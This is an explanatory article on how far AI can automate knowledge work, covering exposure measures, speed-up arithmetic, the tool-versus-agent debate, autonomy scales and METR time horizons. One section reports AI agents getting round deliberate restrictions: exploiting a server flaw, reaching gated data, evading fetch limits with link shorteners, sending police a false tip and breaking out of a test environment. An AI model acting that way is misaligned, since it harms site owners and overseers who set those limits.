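# How far AI can automate knowledge work and AI research, and when AI systems stop being tools

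## What is the difference between automating a task and automating a job?

Knowledge work is paid work whose product is information or decisions, such as analysis, writing, design, software or research. AI systems now do parts of it without help, but their ability varies widely and is strongest in software. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March 2026, Cotra estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, completes about half of the software tasks that take a human expert roughly 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. By November the best models were finishing tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. AI does much less well on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance commissions. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center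 for AI Safety reports that the top-scoring AI system produced work at least as good as the paid professional's on 15.8 percent of projects.

These results are consistent because they come from different kinds of work. The software tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can check the answer. The freelance projects include 3D models, animations and floor plans, and human judges compare each one with the professional's version. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that the tasks models can manage are 40 to 100 times shorter when they have to operate a computer by sight.

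Neither result measures how many jobs AI could take over. The economist David Autor defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output", and his examples range from moving an object to resolving a discrepancy. A job is a set of tasks that one person is responsible for, and that set changes over time. The research group Epoch AI, which quotes Autor's definition in its review of automation forecasts, points out that technology has transformed the daily work of secretaries and software engineers without automating either occupation as a whole.

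Radiology is the usual example of AI automating tasks without automating the job. McKay (2026), in *How much of your job will AI take over?*, recalls a nine-year-old prediction by a prominent scientist that AI would replace radiologists entirely. So far, radiologists have used AI to sharpen images, spot abnormalities and predict disease, but they still talk to patients, take histories and write reports, and they remain responsible for that work.

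AI automates a task when it chooses and carries out each step without a person's help or approval. It augments a person's work when they use it to do the task faster or better but stay responsible for the decisions. The same software can do either. A translator who corrects a machine's draft is augmenting their work, while a company that publishes the draft unread has automated the task. In May 2026, businesses were using AI mainly to supplement employees' work, according to *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026).

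### How economists split occupations into tasks

To estimate how much of the economy's work AI could do, economists usually start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's Occupational Information Network database. It describes over 900 occupations through about 20,000 task statements, which it groups into broader work activities. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, examined 19 studies of AI's impact on work and found that 16 used O\*NET. A task in O\*NET is a recurring duty, such as keeping a certain kind of record, while a task in an AI test is one instance of such a duty, with its own files and right answer. Because both are called tasks, it is easy to overestimate how strongly success on the instance shows that AI can perform the duty.

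The next step is to rate each task for "exposure" to AI. The best-known method, from *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, counts a task as exposed if access to a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) would cut the time it takes by at least half. Human raters and GPT-4 judged the tasks. Some tasks qualified with a language model alone and others only with extra software built around it, so each occupation got three scores. The strictest score ignores the tasks that need extra software, the middle one gives them half credit, and the most generous counts them in full.

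A hypothetical occupation has ten equally important tasks. A language model alone would halve the time needed for three of them, a model with extra software would do so for four more, and neither would do so for the last three. The occupation's exposure is then 30, 50 or 70 percent, depending on whether the four tasks that need extra software are given zero, half or full weight. These percentages don't measure the share of working hours exposed, since the three unexposed tasks might fill most of the week.

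Some newer measures are based on how people use AI. Anthropic matches conversations with its Claude models to O\*NET tasks, and Microsoft matches conversations with its Copilot assistant to work activities. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined these two sources with three sets of ratings and sorted 831 occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. Because BLS first converted every score into a rank, the groups show how exposed occupations are relative to one another. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation at once, an occupation labeled "high" would keep that label.

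BLS says that exposure does not imply job loss. A task can count as exposed if AI halves the time it takes, which still leaves work for a person. Exposure is also a judgment about what is technically possible, while adoption depends on cost, regulation and how willing a firm is to reorganize its work. All five of BLS's sources treat an occupation as a set of independent tasks, but in practice one task often has to wait for another, or makes sense only because the same person does both. Putka and colleagues add that job performance includes much that no task list covers, such as helping a colleague, which psychologists call contextual performance. They expect AI to affect this much less than it affects tasks, and conclude that existing studies may overstate how much of a job AI can do.

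The ratings can also be too low. The three sets that BLS used are based on AI capabilities from no later than mid-2023, before reasoning models and most agents, so an occupation that scored low then might score higher today.

Estimates of automation risk can differ widely depending on whether they assess whole jobs or individual tasks, as an older dispute recounted by Epoch AI shows. In 2013 Frey and Osborne asked AI researchers whether 70 occupations could be fully automated, extrapolated the answers to all other occupations, and estimated that about 50 percent of US employment was at high risk. In 2016 Arntz and colleagues reworked the analysis around the tasks that individual workers reported doing, and estimated 9 percent for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. People with the same job title do different tasks, and few do only those that a machine could handle.

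Ratings are essentially opinions, and researchers have begun to replace them with tests. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) are evaluating AI on more than 3,000 text-based tasks derived from O\*NET, and have collected over 17,000 evaluations from people who work in the relevant jobs. This is much better evidence about tasks, but it doesn't show what happens to a job when some of its tasks are automated.

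### Reasoning models and agents

Most of the recent gains come from reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, which gives it broad knowledge. They then give it problems and reward it for correct answers, which is called reinforcement learning. Epoch AI explains in a primer from early 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, an early Chinese reasoning model, was rewarded only on the basis of its final answers, yet it learned to produce long chains of reasoning that made those answers better. The method needs a great many attempts and an easy way to check each one. Such checks are available in mathematics and programming but mostly not in video editing, where someone has to watch the result and judge it.

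On its own, a reasoning model only produces text. A scaffold is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and the two together are called an agent. The scaffold gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes an action, such as a command to run or a place to click, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, such as an error message or a screenshot. The model then chooses its next action, and this repeats until the work is finished or the budget runs out. For the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours, and usually $50 to spend ($150 for Claude Fable 5, the top scorer). A second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for revision. Such a score reflects the whole setup, so a better scaffold or a larger budget can raise it without any change in the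 model.

### Why a partial speed-up has a ceiling

Suppose an agent does half of someone's work ten times faster. In a 40-hour week, that half shrinks from 20 hours to 2, while the other half still takes 20. The week's work now takes 22 hours, so the person is only 1.82 times faster overall (40/22).

In general, let *s* be the share of working time that AI speeds up and *k* the factor by which it does so. The untouched part still takes 1 − *s* of the original time and the rest takes *s*/*k*, so the whole speeds up by

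1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

With *s* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, the speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 1.82. As *k* grows, *s*/*k* shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1 / (1 − *s*), which is 2 here. It cannot exceed 2, because the other 20 hours of work still take 20 hours. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which says that the part of the work that is not sped up limits the total speedup.

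| Share of time sped up | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

Once AI is fast, making it faster saves less time than extending it to more of the job. In the 40-hour example, going from 10 to 100 times faster saves another 1.8 hours a week, while extending the tenfold speed-up to five more hours of work saves 4.5. Automating most of a job's tasks differs arithmetically from automating the job because the ceiling on the overall speed-up disappears only when *s* reaches 1 and nothing in the job needs a person.

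The total should also include time spent checking the AI's work. The economist Lukas Mann told McKay about spending much less time writing code and much more time checking it. If checking the 2 hours of AI-assisted work in the example takes another 5 hours, the week's work takes 27 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.48.

The formula assumes that people go on doing the same tasks in the same amounts, which they rarely do. Time saved on one task usually goes into others. Freund and Mann built an economic model of this shift in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*. They grouped O\*NET's tasks into 38 clusters and simulated AI completely automating the most susceptible one, processing and analyzing records. In the model, average wages rose in occupations that do a lot of this work, such as financial analysis, because workers had more time for coordination, communication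 and negotiation. However, people who are good with records but poor at dealing with customers tended to change jobs and earn less, while newcomers with the opposite strengths gained the most. This projection depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody has yet observed such a shift on that scale. It fits a more general pattern described in Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, in which work that a technology can take over tends to lose value, while necessary work that it cannot do tends to gain value.

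Demand may also change. If each worker does 1.82 times as much in the same time and demand stays the same, employers need only 55 percent of the hours. If lower prices raise demand by the same factor, employers need as many hours as before, and if demand rises further, they need more. There are some signs of growth. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. But both companies profit from that message, and AI-related projects could grow even if freelance work shrinks overall.

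### Four measures that are easy to confuse

Evidence about AI and work comes from four kinds of measurement, and a result of one kind does not convert directly into another.

| What AI does | How researchers measure it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Completes a task alone | They give an agent a task and score the result | How much of anyone's job consists of such tasks |
| Speeds up a worker | They compare people's time or output with and without AI | Whether the employer cuts staff or asks for more work |
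| Replaces a job | They follow employment and hiring in exposed occupations | Whether AI caused the change |
| Speeds up a field | They compare its progress with an estimate of progress without AI | How fast the field would have moved anyway |

The most common mistake is to treat evidence for the first row as evidence for the third. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that success on eight-hour tasks does not mean AI can automate all jobs. The tasks suit someone with little context, such as a new hire, while an experienced employee draws on years of knowledge about the project. The tasks also come mostly from software and related fields, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The freelance test, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, leaves out projects that need direct contact with the client, so an agent that passed every project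 would still not have shown that it could do a freelancer's job.

Speeding up individual workers doesn't necessarily speed up their field by the same amount, either. Researchers who write code ten times faster may still have to wait for their experiments to finish, so the bottleneck formula applies to a laboratory as much as to a person's week. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That estimate is about one company's rate of progress, and it could be right even if Anthropic had not replaced any researchers.

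## When does an AI system stop being a tool?

A tool, in the ordinary sense, helps a person who then acts. A search engine finds pages and a spreadsheet adds up figures, but a person decides what to do with the results. An agent acts without waiting for that decision. The difference matters for jobs because it separates augmenting a person's work from automating it. It also matters for safety because an agent's mistake can have effects before anyone has seen it. People argued about which kind of AI to build long before either could do much knowledge work.

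### The case for tools and two replies

The Singularity Institute, a charity later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to work out how to give a vastly superhuman AI goals that would be safe for people. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute had assumed such an AI would pursue goals at all. He offered Google Maps as a counterexample. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. Drivers who dislike the route can change the settings and look again. Nothing in the program rewards it for getting drivers to obey, so nothing would lead it to deceive them.

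On this account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given the available data. A tool then displays that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky thought that programmers could almost always build the calculation without the step that acts on it. A very capable AI built this way would still be extremely useful, and people could examine its advice before relying on it.

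He also considered the objection that somebody would build agents anyway to get ahead of rivals. He answered that anyone that reckless would also ignore theories of safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. His answer covers a power-hungry programmer, but not a respectable company that builds agents because its customers would rather have a problem fixed than read advice on how to fix it.

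In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016, Gwern Branwen argues that customers would rather arrive without driving than get good directions. Human approval also takes time. If a person's oversight takes up half the time needed for each decision in high-speed trading, a better algorithm can at most double the speed, because the oversight still takes as long as before. The better the AI becomes, the more a firm gains by removing the person. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

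Branwen also argues that acting makes an AI more capable. An AI that can act can choose which examples to learn from, spend longer on a hard problem, look something up, or try a move and see what happens. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned to play at professional level by predicting human moves, but became superhuman only by playing against itself. The best agent must also be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always do what a tool does by choosing not to act. As Branwen acknowledges, this proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act.

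Branwen also does not accept that tools are safe. A summary can omit the one drawback that matters, and people check a system less as they come to trust it more.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the assumption behind this exchange that advanced AI would be a single mind-like system. He pictured a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a component. One service would develop new ones. Agents would be one kind of product among others, and general intelligence would belong to the collection as a whole. Drexler expected competition to give firms little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, and thought that asking a person for advice would often cost little and work well. He still saw plenty of risk, since such services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and agent-like behavior might emerge from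 a system nobody designed as an agent.

### From two categories to a scale

Engineers in other fields have long treated autonomy as a matter of degree. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. The best-known descendant of that scale is the one for driving automation, which runs from no automation to a car that drives itself everywhere.

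Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, proposed six levels of autonomy for AI in general, defined by the role the AI plays. They argue that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels but doesn't determine which level people should use. For example, someone who owns a self-driving car may still want to drive for pleasure or to teach a learner. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, go further by treating autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Their five levels describe the role left to the user.

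| Level | The AI's role (Morris and colleagues) | The user's role (Feng and colleagues) | What the user can still do (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | – |
| 1 | Tool: automates dull sub-tasks | Operator | Direct all the work and call on the agent when needed |
| 2 | Consultant: does substantial work when asked | Collaborator | Edit the plan and take over at any time |
| 3 | Collaborator: an equal partner | Consultant | Comment, pause the work and request changes |
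| 4 | Expert: leads, with human guidance | Approver | Supply passwords and sign off on important actions |
| 5 | Agent: fully autonomous | Observer | Read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

The levels of the two scales don't match, even where they share a number. "Consultant" refers to the AI in one scale and to the person in the other. The top levels differ more seriously, because Morris and colleagues' fully autonomous AI can still recognize when to consult people, while Feng and colleagues' level 5 user cannot contribute at all. A claim that a product has reached "level 5 autonomy" therefore means little unless the speaker names the scale. In September 2026, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such definitions, listed fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation.

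Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent with access to the web, a code editor and a company's files has much more agency, even if it asks permission at every step. People can therefore limit an AI by restricting what it can access or by requiring it to ask permission.

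One proposed way to measure autonomy is to give an agent a set of tasks with a person on standby. The agent first works alone. If it misses a chosen success rate, the person starts granting approvals, then offers advice, and gets steadily more involved until the agent reaches that rate. The test finds the least human involvement the agent needs to do acceptable work. Ordinary benchmarks don't measure this because they record only whether the agent succeeded by itself.

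*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) uses a similar scale but takes a firmer position. It argues that developers should not build agents at the top level, because humans give up some control with each step up. Feng and colleagues would allow that level where the agent works in a sealed environment, or where human intervention would demonstrably make the result worse.

### Four questions and one coding job

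Each level on these scales combines four things that can vary separately: who sets the goal, who picks the method, who checks the result, and who can stop the work. For example, a manager may let an agent choose its own methods but inspect everything it produces, or approve every step and never look at the outcome.

Suppose an online shop charges some customers the wrong sales tax, and a programmer has to fix it. With autocomplete, the programmer finds the faulty code and starts typing, and the software suggests the rest of the line. With a chat assistant, the programmer describes the fault, pastes in the code, reads the proposed correction and decides whether to use it. With an agent, the programmer writes in the evening that every order must carry the right tax and all the tests must pass, then goes home. The agent searches the code, edits it, runs the tests, tries again when they fail,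 and has a finished change ready by morning.

| | Autocomplete | Chat | Agent left overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The programmer | The programmer | The programmer, though the agent breaks it into smaller goals |
| Who picks the method? | The programmer | The AI proposes and the programmer decides | The agent |
| Who checks the result? | The programmer, line by line | The programmer, before using it | Automated tests at night, the programmer in the morning |
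| Who can stop the work? | The programmer, by ignoring the suggestion | The programmer, by not using the answer | The programmer, who is asleep, or limits set in advance |

Autocomplete and the chat assistant are both tools in Karnofsky's sense, although the chat assistant does far more of the thinking. With either one, the shop's software changes only when the programmer changes it. The same model could power the overnight agent too, but the agent stops being a tool in this sense once it can carry out its own choices, even if it is no more intelligent than the chat assistant.

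The programmer has set the goal throughout. An AI that chose its own research questions would set the goal too. The overnight job mainly changes when the programmer exercises control. The programmer has to decide beforehand which files the agent may touch, how much it may spend, and whether it works on a copy of the code or on the live shop. Test coverage also matters more, because the agent's code can pass every test and still charge the wrong tax in a case that no test covers.

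### How long agents run without a person

Agents usually work in short stretches rather than for hours on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions, some from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and others from software that other firms had built on its models. In Claude Code, the median turn, measured from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted, lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

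This growth was smooth even when new models came out. Anthropic infers that habit and trust contributed to it along with capability, and that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It supports this with METR's estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that figure describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model runs, and it assumes a success rate of only 50 percent. Someone whose agent fails half the time on such tasks has good reason to monitor it closely. Anthropic also sells the product, so it gains when customers delegate more.

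Claude Code asks by default for permission before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. New users did so in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. They seem to have shifted from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Their most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction.

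The agent also pauses on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it paused more often than people interrupted it. In about a third of its pauses, it offered a choice between approaches. Anthropic adds that the agent may not be pausing at the right moments.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each instruction set off around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. In sessions where the agent also did most of the planning, each instruction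 set off about 16 actions.

So people mostly set the goal and leave the method to the AI system. The evidence on whether people check and stop these systems is weaker. In software built by other firms, 73 percent of actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible (for example, emailing a customer). People were involved less often in complex work (67 percent of actions) than in the simplest work (87 percent). Anthropic's own models classified each action separately, without access to any review that took place elsewhere.

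The studies also provide the least evidence about the agents that run longest. The timings come from interactive sessions, and the study of decisions leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. An agent that a company starts automatically every night would not appear in either. Both data sets end by spring 2026 and cover only one company's models.

### Which predictions came true

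The products of 2025 and 2026 don't support Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would run as a tool by default. Developers built agents as soon as the models were good enough, for the ordinary commercial reasons that Branwen gave. But Karnofsky was right that programmers could separate choosing an action from carrying it out. Claude Code does this with a permission prompt, which users can switch off. He also suggested that people might drop particular steps of human review once experience had shown that this was safe, which is close to what experienced users now do.

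Branwen was also right about learning. The reasoning models behind today's agents owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. But they still acquire their broad knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, which is how one would train a tool, so the two approaches have complemented each other more than they have competed. The forecast that people would stop checking was partly right, since people approve fewer steps, but the most experienced users interrupt more.

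Drexler's picture fits the way people use agents better than the way developers build them. Customers rent an agent for a bounded task and do most of the planning themselves, much as he expected. But he imagined many specialized systems, whereas one general model now translates, writes code and answers customers' questions. Instructions and permissions are the main limits on what the model does in each service, and they are easier to get around than a lack of ability would be.

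### Why autonomy changes who gains

Whether AI acts alone also affects whose work it makes more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025) models this. In the model, people differ in how much they know and work on problems of varying difficulty. Someone who cannot solve a problem can ask a more knowledgeable person, but answering takes that person's time. Firms therefore form hierarchies, in which less knowledgeable "workers" handle routine problems and "solvers" handle the exceptions.

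In a numerical example, a worker can solve 20 percent of problems and an expert 95 percent, and an expert takes half as long to answer a question as to attempt a problem. Each worker asks an expert about the other 80 percent of their problems, which takes up 40 percent of an expert's time, so two experts can support five workers. In the time it takes to attempt one problem each, the seven people would solve 2.9 problems working separately and 4.75 as a team.

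The example now adds an AI that can solve 85 percent of problems, with plenty of computing power to run it. A non-autonomous AI can only give advice, so some computing power sits idle and using it costs nothing. A worker who consults the AI solves 85 percent of problems and keeps the whole gain.

An autonomous AI can also work on problems by itself. Computing power now has a price, because any unit used for advice could be solving problems instead. The worker still solves 85 percent of problems with the AI's advice but, after paying for it, keeps the equivalent of only 51 percent. The expert can supervise about 13 AI agents, because each solves 85 percent of its problems unaided and needs help only with the rest. After paying for the agents, the expert earns the equivalent of 1.33 solved problems, compared with 0.95 when working alone.

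In general, non-autonomous AI helps the least knowledgeable people most, while autonomous AI mainly helps the most knowledgeable. Total output is higher with autonomous AI because all the available computing power is used. A rule that restricted AI to giving advice would therefore reduce inequality but also lower total output.

The effects also depend on how capable the autonomous AI is. If it is only as capable as a routine worker, the best experts switch to supervising AI, and the least knowledgeable people face new competition while getting help from weaker experts. IESE Insight's *How to understand AI's potential impact on knowledge jobs*, a summary from the business school where both economists work, gives the example of a law firm. An AI as good as an average junior lawyer lowers junior lawyers' pay and raises demand for partners. A more advanced AI can benefit the least knowledgeable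 people too, by giving them cheap access to expert help.

These results depend on what the non-autonomous AI cannot do. IESE Insight describes an AI that cannot produce anything without human help, and concludes that more knowledgeable people gain more from it because they are better at helping. In the published version, the AI helps people instead, and less knowledgeable people gain more. The model also ranks everyone on a single scale of knowledge and assumes that the best humans still know more than the AI. Ide and Talamàs find that if the AI matched the best humans, the most knowledgeable people would lose as well.

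Some evidence fits the model. Ide and Talamàs point out that the experiments in which AI helped beginners most tested AI that gives advice, so the results may not carry over to agents. In the Claude Code data, where the AI does act, users who knew more about the subject generally did better. Anthropic found clear evidence of success in 15 percent of sessions where the user seemed to be a novice, and in 28 to 33 percent where the user had at least intermediate knowledge. However, experts did only slightly better than intermediate users, whereas the model implies that experts should gain the most.

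### When agents work around restrictions

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. In one of them, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a model sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall someone who matched the description.

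A faulty tool usually fails in ways that don't serve its purpose, as when a calculator with a broken key gives wrong sums. Most of Claude's actions, however, worked. When a restriction blocked one route to the data, the model found another. Developers train agents to do this, and customers pay for it when the obstacle is a missing file or a failed test, but in these cases the obstacle was a limit that someone had set on purpose. The police tip looks more like a malfunction, since it is hard to think of a legitimate task that it would have advanced.

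This is agency in choosing methods, and the October cases show little sign of agency in choosing goals. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for a model that pursues a motivation of its own against a user's instructions, and getting past a paywall to finish an assigned task requires no such motivation. In more serious incidents, models attacked outside systems during security tests, but Anthropic found that they kept to their assigned exercises and never tried to hide what they had done. Confusion about whether the situation was real doesn't fully explain their behavior, however. When researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model acknowledged that harm was more likely and attacked anyway.

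Some writers see such behavior as an early sign of something worse. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book warning of human extinction from AI, argues that training AIs to be more effective also makes them more driven, whether or not their developers want that. One of its examples is an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to repair a broken test. The October cases support the claim about persistence, but they don't show that persistence turns into goals of the model's own. They could hardly settle the question, because Anthropic investigated its own models and withheld many details to protect the organizations involved.

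They do show that the condition in Branwen's proof doesn't yet hold. An agent is at least as good as a tool only if it has learned when not to act, and these agents hadn't learned this. Anthropic responded by restricting some kinds of internet access during testing.

### Who answers for what an agent does

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of. Their idea of control includes audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and limiting a system's access to what it needs, as engineers already do with other complex machinery. It does not require a person to approve every action. They expect such control to make up a growing share of human work, and they expect poorly controlled AI to be too unreliable to make business sense. They called AI transformative in a November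 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, but still held that people and organizations will set the pace of change.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants companies to treat an advanced AI model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. He also wants an authorized person to always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task. The comparison is useful because companies already know how to limit the damage a trusted employee can do. But it fails when something goes wrong, because a model, unlike an employee, has no job to lose or money to be sued for.

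Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists the same month that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. If the law could blame the agent, the people who built it, gave it access and left it running could more easily avoid blame. The Pope also wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight.

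None of the three thinks that an agent's independence excuses the people behind it. But holding those people responsible is only fair if they had a real chance to prevent the harm. Feng and colleagues worry that users who approve one request after another will start approving them without reading, and then their approval proves very little. The programmer who left an agent to fix the sales tax can be held responsible for giving it access to the live shop when a copy would have been enough, but not for each choice it made during the night.

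## How long a task can AI complete on its own?

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete on its own is the time horizon, which METR introduced in 2025. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4, released in 2023, a horizon of about 4 minutes. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

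METR notes that when agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than a person, partly because they can often write working code in one go.

### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on each task before testing any AI on it. METR's contractors have an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They get the same instructions and generally the same tools as the AI, and work as fast as they can.

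About four people typically attempt each task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four hours, the task counts as two hours long. METR had no valid human time for 29 percent of the 228 tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate for those.

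A task has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, because many people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

METR then runs an agent six times on each task, and a program scores each result. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score without doing the work, and correct the scores where necessary.

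The last step is to fit a curve to the agent's successes and failures. If *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes people time *t*, METR assumes that

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success, so an 80 percent chance means odds of 4 to 1. The constant α reflects how capable the agent is overall, and β is how much the logarithm of the odds falls each time task length doubles. METR chooses the α and β that best fit the agent's results. At the 50 percent horizon the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power of α/β. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which the fitted curve gives an 80 percent chance of success.

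A model with a 50 percent chance of success at a given task length may always succeed on some tasks of that length and always fail on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

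### A worked example

METR estimated the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and its 80 percent horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes. These two points determine the curve. The longer horizon is 10.3 times the shorter, or 3.36 doublings. Over that range the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so their natural logarithm falls by 1.386. Dividing 1.386 by 3.36 gives a β of 0.41, which means each doubling in task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

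This also gives the chance of success on tasks of any other length. Going from a 12-hour task to a 48-hour one doubles the length twice, so the odds of success fall to 0.66 × 0.66 = 0.44, which is a 30 percent chance.

| Time the task takes a person | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The model can still complete some tasks longer than 12 hours, and it fails some that are much shorter. A business might want 99 percent reliability before it stopped checking an agent's work, but the same curve reaches 99 percent only for tasks of about 19 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

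The bottom rows of the table are also less certain than they look. With the same β, the chance of success on a 48-hour task would be 21 percent at 5.3 hours, the low end of Cotra's margin of error, and 55 percent at 66 hours, the high end.

### How fast horizons have grown

The 2025 paper found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, roughly tripling each year. Growth has since sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of about 4.3 months for models released since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) extended the measurements to longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal, horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months, a rate that amounts to tenfold growth in a year.

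Forecasters who expected the older trend to continue were too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now have a horizon of about a working week, close to that upper figure, although this estimate comes from a different set of tasks.

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, attributed the recent rapid growth to reinforcement learning and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. The November figures don't show a slowdown yet.

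The same proportional increase in time horizon can take more improvement at some points on this trend than at others. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so this effect can't explain their latest gains.

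### Why the best models are hard to measure

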